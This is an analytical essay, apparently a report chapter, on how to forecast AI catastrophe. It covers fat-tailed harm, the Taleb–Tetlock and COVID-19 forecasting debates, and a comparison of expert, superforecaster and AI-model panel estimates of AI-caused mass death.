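Anyone could calculate the odds of every outcome in the examples with doubling software and spreading failures, as in the coin game in the first section. There are three other arguments that some things are unpredictable even in principle, but each rules out less than people often suppose.

Sensitivity to initial conditions, or chaos, makes exact long-range weather forecasts impossible, and it can do the same in a system with one simple rule. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting from 0.3 and from 0.300001 gives almost the same sequence at first, but the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after about 20 steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. As with summer temperatures, though, the frequencies are stable and there are no extremes. For almost any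 starting point, about 20% of the numbers are above 0.9, and none is above 1.

Some simple programs behave so intricately that the only way to learn their exact state after a million steps is to run every step. One such program updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. This property is called computational irreducibility, an idea that the scientist Stephen Wolfram popularised in 2002. If an AI system has it, nobody can work out everything the system will do without in effect running it. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2025) objects that the difficulty depends on the level of description. Nobody can follow every air molecule in a room, but a one-line law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the air. It remains an open question whether AI and the society around it obey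 any such simple law, and nobody has found one that covers catastrophes.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, preparing for an industrial world would have been useful, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

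Popper accepted social forecasts of what would follow under stated conditions. His argument also concerns the content of discoveries, so it doesn't prevent anyone from extrapolating how fast a technology improves. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discuss forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 description of what AI would look like in 2026. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but think its predictions about the effects on society were much less successful. This is a reason to trust forecasts of catastrophe less, because they depend on both.

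All three limits make detailed accounts of how AI will cause a disaster less believable, whether frightening or reassuring, but they don't change how likely a disaster is.

### The case that society will slow the shocks down

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the parts of the economy where failures would be most dangerous. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason organizations are cautious about more complicated models is that these fail in ways that tests miss. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed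 antibiotics.

They also argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones, so an AI that took instructions too literally would fail early, when little was at stake. Institutions also respond when automation causes trouble. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, possibly in part because of automated trading. Regulators then introduced new automatic halts to trading.

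If this is right, it weakens several of the mechanisms. Slow adoption gives defenders time to stop a fault before it doubles again, and trading halts make one sale less likely to trigger the next. But the argument works best for failures that give a small warning first. The flash crash, for example, led to better rules partly because the market survived it. A system can pass every minor test and still fail when thousands of copies interact, because no minor test includes thousands of copies.

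Checks also have to be frequent enough to catch a problem in time. In an example by Nagaraj and Lee, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and reaches it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second detects the drift after about 3.5 seconds on average. By the same formula, one that checks every 30 seconds would take more than 17 minutes.

How fast AI is spreading depends on what one counts. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, an opinion article (Gordon, 2026), puts the share of companies using AI at almost 90% and the share seeing results at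 6%. These figures are compatible, since many people and companies can use AI while using it little or gaining little from it. The risk of a shared failure depends more on how many companies use AI than on how much they use or gain from it, because a company becomes exposed to a faulty model when it connects the model to its systems, which may be years before it earns anything from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI and concede that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data. They say they are describing the median outcome. If the harm has a fat tail, someone can be right about the median and badly wrong about the average harm.

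### Extremes that give warning

Sornette disputes a different assumption, that the worst events arrive without warning. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) argues that some extreme events, which it calls dragon-kings, have a mechanism of their own. Its examples include financial crashes, epileptic seizures and the failure of materials under stress. Such events tend to occur when a system approaches a tipping point, and the approach produces warning signs: the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, its fluctuations grow, and its parts begin to move together. If a power law instead describes events of every size, then, as *Prediction* (2010) explains, a great earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop growing, and nothing about its start distinguishes it from the others.

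These signs show that a change is getting closer but don't give its date. Sornette reports that his research group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in the Chinese stock market. These successes don't show how often the method raised false alarms, which anyone deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know.

If some AI catastrophes are dragon-kings, monitoring might catch those that build up inside a system. But if the largest events have a separate cause, a tail exponent estimated from smaller events will understate the risk of them. An attacker also need not wait for the system to become unstable, so there may be no warning signs to detect.

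A warning is also useless if nobody passes it on. Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 disasters and found that people had often known of the danger and concealed it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data linking cold weather to damaged seals, but managers launched it at 2°C. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Perrow's, because an organisation can reward people for reporting bad news more easily than it can simplify a nuclear plant.

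### What the evidence covers so far

Contagion is the mechanism best supported by evidence from AI itself. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an experimental AI worm that copied itself across a network and kept going as a swarm when individual attacks failed. Ordinary malware has already caused harm by spreading outside the laboratory. Nagaraj and Lee cite research on NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack whose damage spread from firm to firm along supply chains. Contagion among different banks' AI agents has so far been shown only in Nagaraj and Lee's equations.

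The danger of shared components is well established in software and finance. Nagaraj and Lee cite an estimate that an attack on the five most active American banks could affect about a third of the wholesale payment network by value. The same danger likely applies when many companies rely on one AI model, because the model is also software that can receive a bad update, but the amount of harm that would follow is much harder to estimate.

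The evidence is weakest for the existence of a threshold beyond which an AI system suddenly becomes catastrophic. Perrier has shown what such a threshold could imply, but nobody has identified which parameter would have to cross it or measured how close any real system is to crossing it.

The demonstrated cases also involve computers and money. To kill 800 million people, a failure would have to reach something that can kill on that scale, such as a pathogen, nuclear weapons or the food supply. The evidence for contagion between computers doesn't show how likely that is.

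## Forecasting an event and forecasting the size of the harm

Because the mechanisms are so uncertain, most forecasters only estimate the chance that some event crosses a threshold, such as killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how far past the threshold the harm could go.

Traders distinguish between the chance that a market will rise and how far it might move. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicted that the market would rise but bet that it would fall. The prediction and the bet were consistent. If a market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, it will probably rise, but a bet against it earns 1.1% on average.

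### From a probability to an expected harm

Let P(x) be the chance that harm exceeds x, and let K be the threshold. Leaving out events that stay below K, the expected harm is

K · P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx,

where the integral runs from K upwards. The first term is what the expected harm would be if every event that reached the threshold stopped there. The second term adds the rest, weighting each further death by the chance that the toll climbs that high. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, stress that the second term can dominate the first when the tail is fat. For a power law with an α above 1, the two terms add up to

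K · P(K) · α/(α − 1).

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance of more than a million deaths. If every such event killed exactly a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000. With a power law it depends on α:

| Tail exponent α | Expected deaths, no ceiling | Expected deaths, ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 110,000 | 69,000 |
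| 0.6 | infinite | 900,000 |

The last column counts any toll above 8 billion as exactly 8 billion. The 1% forecast is equally accurate in every row, but the capped expected toll in the last row is 60 times the one in the first. About 40% of the last row's expected toll comes from a 1-in-22,000 chance that everyone dies. An α of 0.6 is not far-fetched, since Cirillo and Taleb estimated roughly that value for epidemics.

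Multiplying the threshold by the probability of passing it is a shortcut that works well when the tail is thin. If a quantity follows a standard bell curve and has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, the shortcut is only about 13% too low, and the error shrinks as the threshold rises. With a power law the error never shrinks, because the average event past any threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold. Taleb concludes that under fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster". Like the shortcut, an insurance policy that paid a fixed sum to anyone who became "very ill" would ignore how severe each case was.

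The probability of passing a threshold and the expected harm from passing it can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with a lognormal distribution whose average stays fixed while its spread grows. Suppose the average is a million deaths. When the logarithm of the toll has a standard deviation of 1, there is a 31% chance of more than a million deaths, and those cases contribute about 690,000 to the average. With a standard deviation of 4, the chance is only 2.3%, but those cases contribute about 980,000. A forecaster who correctly lowered the probability from 31% to 2.3% would reassure people when the expected harm from such events had risen. This reversal depends on the threshold being near the average. At 100 million deaths, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases the probability from about 2 in 10 million to about 5 in 10,000, and the expected harm rises with it.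 So for catastrophic thresholds, the two often move together.

### How an error in the probability becomes an error in the size

Planners sometimes work backwards. They pick a small probability and ask how large an event they must prepare for, as a water authority does when it designs a dyke. For a power law, the size that matches a probability P is

x = L · P^(−1/α),

where L sets the scale. Halving the probability multiplies the matching size by 1.26 if α is 3, and by 3.2 if α is 0.6. If the forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, the planner is wrong by a factor of about 2 in the first case and 46 in the second.

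Taleb, Richman and colleagues prove a stronger result by treating the probability itself as uncertain. They describe it with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, a, is lower when more of the weight lies close to zero. The matching size then has a finite average only if α is greater than 1/a. If someone considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, a is 1, so α must be above 1. They conclude that a small, controlled error in the probability can produce an infinite error in the size.

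The proof is sound, but the average is infinite because forecasters cannot rule out probabilities very close to zero. A forecast of 2%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, can have a = 2, which makes the average finite even when α = 0.6. With the same α, a forecast of 2%, give or take 2 points, can have a = 1, which makes the average infinite. A modest improvement in the forecast can therefore turn an infinite average into a finite one, which counts against the paper's claim that better forecasts have no practical benefit. The ceiling on deaths also keeps the average finite in practice, though it may still be enormous.

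### A collaboration that broke down

Taleb made this argument with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They separated "binary" questions, which have a yes-or-no answer, from "vanilla" exposures, a traders' term for gains and losses that can take many values. They warned that decision-makers often answer the binary question and believe they have also dealt with the vanilla exposure. In their example, a few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw that the First World War would kill twenty million people (extract in Hedge Fund Alpha, *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*).

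Tetlock and Taleb then fell out. In posts on Twitter, Tetlock blamed both Taleb's behaviour on the site and a substantive disagreement. Tetlock thought that nobody can prepare for every threat, so governments must set priorities, and that they can't do so sensibly without putting probabilities on tail risks. Taleb declined to take part in the forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency.

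By 2019 Taleb was criticizing how such tournaments score forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 1% to a war that then breaks out scores 0.98 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1, whether the war kills a thousand people or a billion. Because the score on each question is capped at 1, it is thin-tailed even when the harm is fat-tailed.

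Taleb's best example is a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move, and forecasts that the average move will be below 1. In one week, the price moves by 1 on five days and doesn't move on the other two, so the fund gains 2. In another week, the price doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5 on the seventh, so the fund loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast was right both times. Morgan Stanley made a similar mistake with real money in 2007. It correctly expected house prices to fall, but it had arranged to profit from a mild fall and lost $10 billion when the fall was severe.

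### COVID-19 as a test case

In June 2020 the organisers of a debate for the *International Journal of Forecasting* asked Taleb and John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed, and both thought it had. According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on a single number.

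Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) described several epidemic forecasts that were far too high. Scientists had told New York's governor that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 patients in hospital. One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. For the swine flu of 2009, modellers had predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths, and 457 people died. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed, among other things, poor early data, models in which everyone mixes equally, groupthink, and the tendency of extreme forecasts to get published. They thought better data and open code would help with several of these problems.

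A small error in a growth rate becomes a huge error after compounding. Suppose an epidemic will grow for 30 days at a continuous rate of either 10% or 30% a day, with equal odds. Cases multiply by about 20 at the lower rate and about 8,100 at the higher one, for an average of about 4,060. A modeller who used the middle rate of 20% would predict a factor of only about 400. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes it a central argument that uncertainty about growth raises the expected toll as well as widening the range.

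Taleb's side thought that even forecasts that came true by luck would have been mistaken. In an opening post, Taleb (2020) wrote that variables with an α of 1 or below are "simply, not forecastable", because they have no finite average to forecast. He added that, as a rule of thumb, variables with an α up to 2.5 can't be forecast in practice either. For the "80/20" distribution, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, it would take about a hundred trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

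This is a good argument against forecasting an average, but a poor one against forecasting whether deaths will pass a million. Taleb and colleagues accept that the chance of passing a threshold can be forecast even when the average cannot, but they consider such a forecast useless for managing risk.

Ioannidis and colleagues called the criticism of single-number forecasts a straw man, saying that serious modellers use the full range of outcomes with a probability for each. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

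Later evidence supports Gelman. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. In the growth phases of three large waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. So forecasters who give a full distribution may still make it too narrow when the situation is getting worse. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models did worse than a forecast of no change in case numbers.

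Ioannidis and colleagues also complained of "astounding selection bias" in the list of 72 epidemics, because thousands of outbreaks with over 1,000 deaths have probably gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory studies the largest events on purpose, and that random samples of 30 epidemics from the list still gave an α below 1. Each side is right about a different quantity. Leaving out small outbreaks has little effect on the shape of the tail among large ones, so it needn't change α. But it does change the estimated chance that a newly detected outbreak will become large, which is the event probability.

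They also disagreed about whether evidence makes the tail thinner. Taleb and colleagues held that the scale of a pandemic may change as people learn about the disease, but its tail properties don't. In the version accepted by the journal, Ioannidis and colleagues allowed that extreme value theory may be useful before and early in a crisis, but thought it less relevant once data are plentiful. Ioannidis and colleagues have the better argument about any particular disease. If a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, it can't kill more than about 80 million even if everyone catches it, and a tail estimated from the Black Death doesn't account for that limit. Taleb and colleagues can reply that viruses mutate, which is a reason to give worse outcomes some probability but not to ignore what doctors have learned.

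In hindsight, both the alarming COVID-19 forecasts and the people who mocked them look bad. Ioannidis and colleagues contrasted the 410,000 deaths recorded by 8 June 2020 with the more than 50 million from the 1918 influenza, though they warned that millions might still die in later waves. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect deaths. Some of the forecasts may have failed partly because people reacted to them, for example by staying at home when they heard that hospitals would overflow. Taleb and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge such a forecast by its accuracy alone. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that modellers would use this effect to excuse all their errors. It is hard to tell how much of the error it explains without knowing what would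 have happened if nobody had reacted.

### Hits and false alarms

During the COVID-19 debate, Taleb and colleagues also attacked what they called the "superforecasting masquerade", the use of sports-like tournaments instead of extreme value theory to assess tails. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that nobody had designed the tournaments for that. IARPA wanted intelligence analysts to make better judgements about questions that would soon be resolved, so the organisers chose events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely, such as the possible fall of the Assad regime in 2013. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's programme had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its competitors, including intelligence analysts with classified information.

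Tetlock and colleagues then offered a way to combine the two approaches, taken from signal detection theory. Anyone who raises alarms has a hit rate, the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that do. Being readier to raise the alarm increases both. Skill improves the exchange between them. Tetlock and colleagues gave these illustrative figures, loosely based on tournament results:

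| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, forecasters supply the predictive skill, and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will accept. Taleb in effect advises them to accept a great many. Forecasting and Taleb's advice are then complementary, and a government could use both.

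The framework is useful, but it still requires an estimate of how large the harm would be. If 100 of 10,000 possible threats are real, superforecasters with a hit rate of 50% would catch 50 of them and raise about 1,580 false alarms. At a hit rate of 99%, they would catch 49 more and raise about 7,330 more false alarms, or roughly 150 for each extra threat caught. That is worthwhile only if missing a real threat does more than about 150 times as much harm as a false alarm. Policymakers can't judge this from a forecast of whether a threat will happen, so they also have to estimate how bad a missed threat would be.

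The calculation also needs a figure for how many threats are real, so it is a problem for Taleb too. Somebody who accepts 150 false alarms for one more hit has judged the probabilities, even if they never write them down. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a worst-case story must become before even the theorists of extreme values dismiss it. They argue that, without an answer, precaution gives a veto to anyone with a frightening story.

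Tetlock and colleagues also expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they admit that nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. The figures in the table come from questions with ordinary odds, so they may not hold for a 1-in-10,000 risk. For tail risks, they would ask forecasters for a whole distribution of outcomes and use a score that penalizes overconfidence more severely, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, the Brier score hardly distinguishes someone who gave it one chance in a thousand from someone who gave it one in a million, while the logarithmic penalty is twice as large for the second forecaster. But when the question is yes-or-no, neither score takes the size of the disaster into account.

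### What the 2023 reply settled

Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the compromise. They left most of Tetlock's points unanswered because they thought earlier papers had covered them, and they denied that the 2013 paper had called the two methods complementary. They mainly argued that the probability of passing a threshold is always thin-tailed, because it lies between 0 and 1, while the harm may be fat-tailed. A bet on the probability therefore can't protect anyone against the harm, and they inferred from this that skill at predicting the probability gives "no information" about the harm.

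That inference goes too far, as their own mathematical identity shows. Its first term, K · P(K), sets a minimum for the expected harm, so raising a well-founded probability raises that minimum. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected harm rises in proportion to the probability. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% instead of 1%. With the same tail, the expected harm would be ten times as large. Taleb, Richman and colleagues prefer the example of a forecast for a conflict in the South China Sea that rises from 15% to 17%, and doubt that the change would affect any practical decision. They may well be right in that case, since the expected harm rises by only about 13%.

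Taleb is right mathematically that the probability of an event differs from the harm it does, and that errors in estimating the first grow when they are carried into estimates of the second. This doesn't show that probabilities are useless. Whether tournaments should measure tails depends on their purpose, and Tetlock's account of that purpose is convincing. A method for predicting naval skirmishes isn't a fraud because it fails to predict the death toll of a world war. But a good record on such questions doesn't prove skill at estimating the expected harm from AI, and nothing in Tetlock's reply shows that it does.

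Both sides left the hardest questions unanswered. Tetlock and colleagues produced no evidence that forecasters can estimate very small probabilities well, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues never explained how to recognise a risk claim that deserves no response. The 2020 paper did call some claims "frivolous" and limited its advice to fat-tailed, multiplicative processes that threaten a whole system. But someone has to decide whether AI is such a process, and with no usable record of losses, that decision is itself a judgement about what is likely. Both sides also raised challenges that don't help answer these questions. Tetlock wanted to see the returns on Taleb's investment strategy, and Taleb wanted to know why good forecasters aren't rich.

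### Asking about several sizes

Yes-or-no questions can partly capture the size of the harm if they cover several thresholds. A forecaster can give the chance of more than a million deaths, then of more than 10 million, and so on. Any two answers give an estimate of the tail exponent, α, between those thresholds. If the chances are 1% and 0.25%, α is about 0.6, and if they are 1% and 0.001%, α is 3. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks AI experts about more than one level of harm. Its panel's answers of 62% and 2% would imply an α of only about 0.2 if both thresholds counted only deaths.

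Forecasting the probability of harm at more thresholds also narrows the range of expected harm, without assuming a power law. If we know only that there is a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, and that at most 8 billion people can die, the expected toll from events that kill more than a million could be anywhere from 10,000 to 80 million, a factor of 8,000. If we also know that the chance is 0.25% for more than 10 million deaths, 0.063% for more than 100 million and 0.016% for more than a billion, that expected toll must be between about 230,000 and 2 million, a factor of about nine.

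Taleb objects that reproducing an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of such bets. This is true of losses without a limit, but the number of possible deaths is limited. The more serious problem is that the result depends heavily on the smallest probabilities, and nobody has shown that forecasters can tell a 1-in-6,000 chance from a 1-in-60,000 one. The extra questions at least make forecasters state what they believe about the worst cases.

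For an AI catastrophe as defined here, the death toll can vary much less above the threshold, because an event that kills at least 800 million people can't kill more than ten times that number. With a 2% probability, the expected toll from such events is about 24 million if α is 3 and about 76 million, or three times as many, if α is 0.6. The forecasts in the first section also differ by a factor of three, with the expert panel at 2% and the AI models at 6%. Above this threshold, an error in the event probability can therefore matter as much as an error about the tail, at least if one counts only people alive today. The forecast still leaves out all smaller disasters, including one that kills 700 million people.

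## Current forecasts of AI catastrophe and the record of those who made them

The 2% and 6% forecasts come from two of the five main exercises in which researchers asked a panel to estimate the risk of disaster from AI. The panels answered different questions in different years, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

The oldest exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good arguments. Because the organisers couldn't score forecasts for 2100 for decades, they also rewarded participants for accurately guessing each other's forecasts of distant events. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results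 with the institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals must be the wrong way round. The AI experts' medians come from only about 30 people.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who already disagreed strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls this an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Their forecasts show how far apart the two groups are, but not how common each view is.

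The institute also runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the panel's monthly surveys, the ninth of which produced the 2% figure. The 6% figure comes from the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks four leading AI models similar questions and takes the median answer.

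In the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again.

| Panel | Date of forecasts | What counts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 88 superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
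| XPT, 30 AI experts | June–Oct 2022 | Same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT, 88 superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT, 29 AI experts | June–Oct 2022 | Same | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 11 sceptics | Apr–May 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | – | – | 0.12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 11 concerned experts | Apr–May 2023 | Same | – | – | 20% |
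| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, four AI models | Sept 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of an event that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| MIT study, 272 experts | Late 2025 | One AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | – | – |

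The MIT figure is an average of the experts' answers, and all the others are medians.

### What each panel counted as a catastrophe

The MIT panel looks far more alarmed than the rest. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as weapons design and deception. That is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for roughly the same period.

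But LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths as the MIT definition, which an event can also meet without killing anyone. An AI failure that did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, which caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the MIT definition, and so would a worldwide collapse of democracy.

A fairer comparison comes from another LEAP question, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave this no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave nearly as high a chance to a single risk out of 24, so it may still be the more worried group, but by far less than a factor of 70. Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. They put the chance of this smaller event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

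The 24 MIT probabilities can't be added up, because the risks overlap. If an AI helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the event could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". Saeri and colleagues also warn that their 10% line is only a way of comparing the risks, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. It compares the results with the 10% limit for "intolerable" risks, so its conclusions depend a good deal on where that line falls.

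Whether a death toll counts as a catastrophe in the XPT depends on how quickly people die. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death might not have qualified, because it killed people over decades and the XPT allowed five years. A slow decline in population caused by AI would not count either.

Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. If terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus, some people will blame the AI and others the terrorists. In the LEAP survey, those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers. Two people could therefore expect the same future but give different probabilities of an "AI catastrophe". Comparing forecasts for catastrophes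 of any kind avoids this problem. LEAP's experts gave a 4.2% probability of one by 2050, and the forecast from AIRO's models was 8.5%, about twice as high. For AI catastrophes alone, the models' forecast was three times as high as the experts'.

Definitions also change when people repeat each other's figures. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute cites this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Axios also reports that inside an AI company, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A number used that way shouldn't go into a calculation of expected harm.

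### The same forecasts at different dates

The choice of date can make two panels seem to agree or disagree. The forecasts from LEAP's experts and AIRO's models are similar for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.3% from the experts and 0.47% from the models), but the models' figure for 2050 is three times the experts'.

The LEAP experts' answers imply a fairly steady risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year throughout the century. The AI models' forecasts put the risk at only 0.01% for the next twelve months, but imply nearly 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, then about half that until 2100. The models' forecasts therefore show a dangerous period in the 2030s and 2040s that doesn't appear in the experts' answers as a group. A government that looked only at the 2030 figures would miss this difference.

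Even the two camps in the adversarial collaboration nearly agree over a long enough horizon. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned experts 40%. The wider definition must account for some of this convergence, but timing also matters a great deal. The median concerned expert thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. They disagree about whether we have 20 years to prepare or 400, and the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% by 2100 greatly understates their worry about AI.

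### Percentages and odds

The XPT's organisers also found that the form of a question can greatly change people's estimates. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to express the chance as "1 in X", after showing them ten examples that included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

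The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the odds format and how much to the examples. Mentioning lightning and presidents may have pulled the answers down. Asking for a percentage may have pushed the original answers up, because few people would think of writing 0.000003%. Either way, it's hard to believe that these respondents had a definite probability in mind before they were asked for one.

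Experts' numbers may be just as unreliable. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect on the tournament's own participants, since most experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems right, but the follow-up covered only the public, and a smaller effect could still be large. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would reduce the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction to about 1 in 20,000. Ezra Karger, who helped lead the tournament, concedes the general point in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*: "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

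The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI experts about the same milestones in two ways. Some questions asked for the year by which an event had a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and others asked how likely it was by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but the experts' answers didn't match on any of the prediction questions, so the researchers averaged the two.

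Sometimes a figure reported as a probability is not one. The LEAP organisers once asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported it as if it were a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a reader objected, as recorded in a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

The method of combining answers also matters, because individual forecasters disagree so much. In the XPT data, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is around 100 billion times the lowest. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and the tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 5%. Since the MIT study uses averages, a few very worried experts could account for some of its higher numbers.

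### Months of argument, little agreement

The XPT's organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, partly because the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates, which could not be checked soon, but not for near ones. But somebody who sincerely expected the danger to arrive in the 2040s would forecast the same pattern. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain away.

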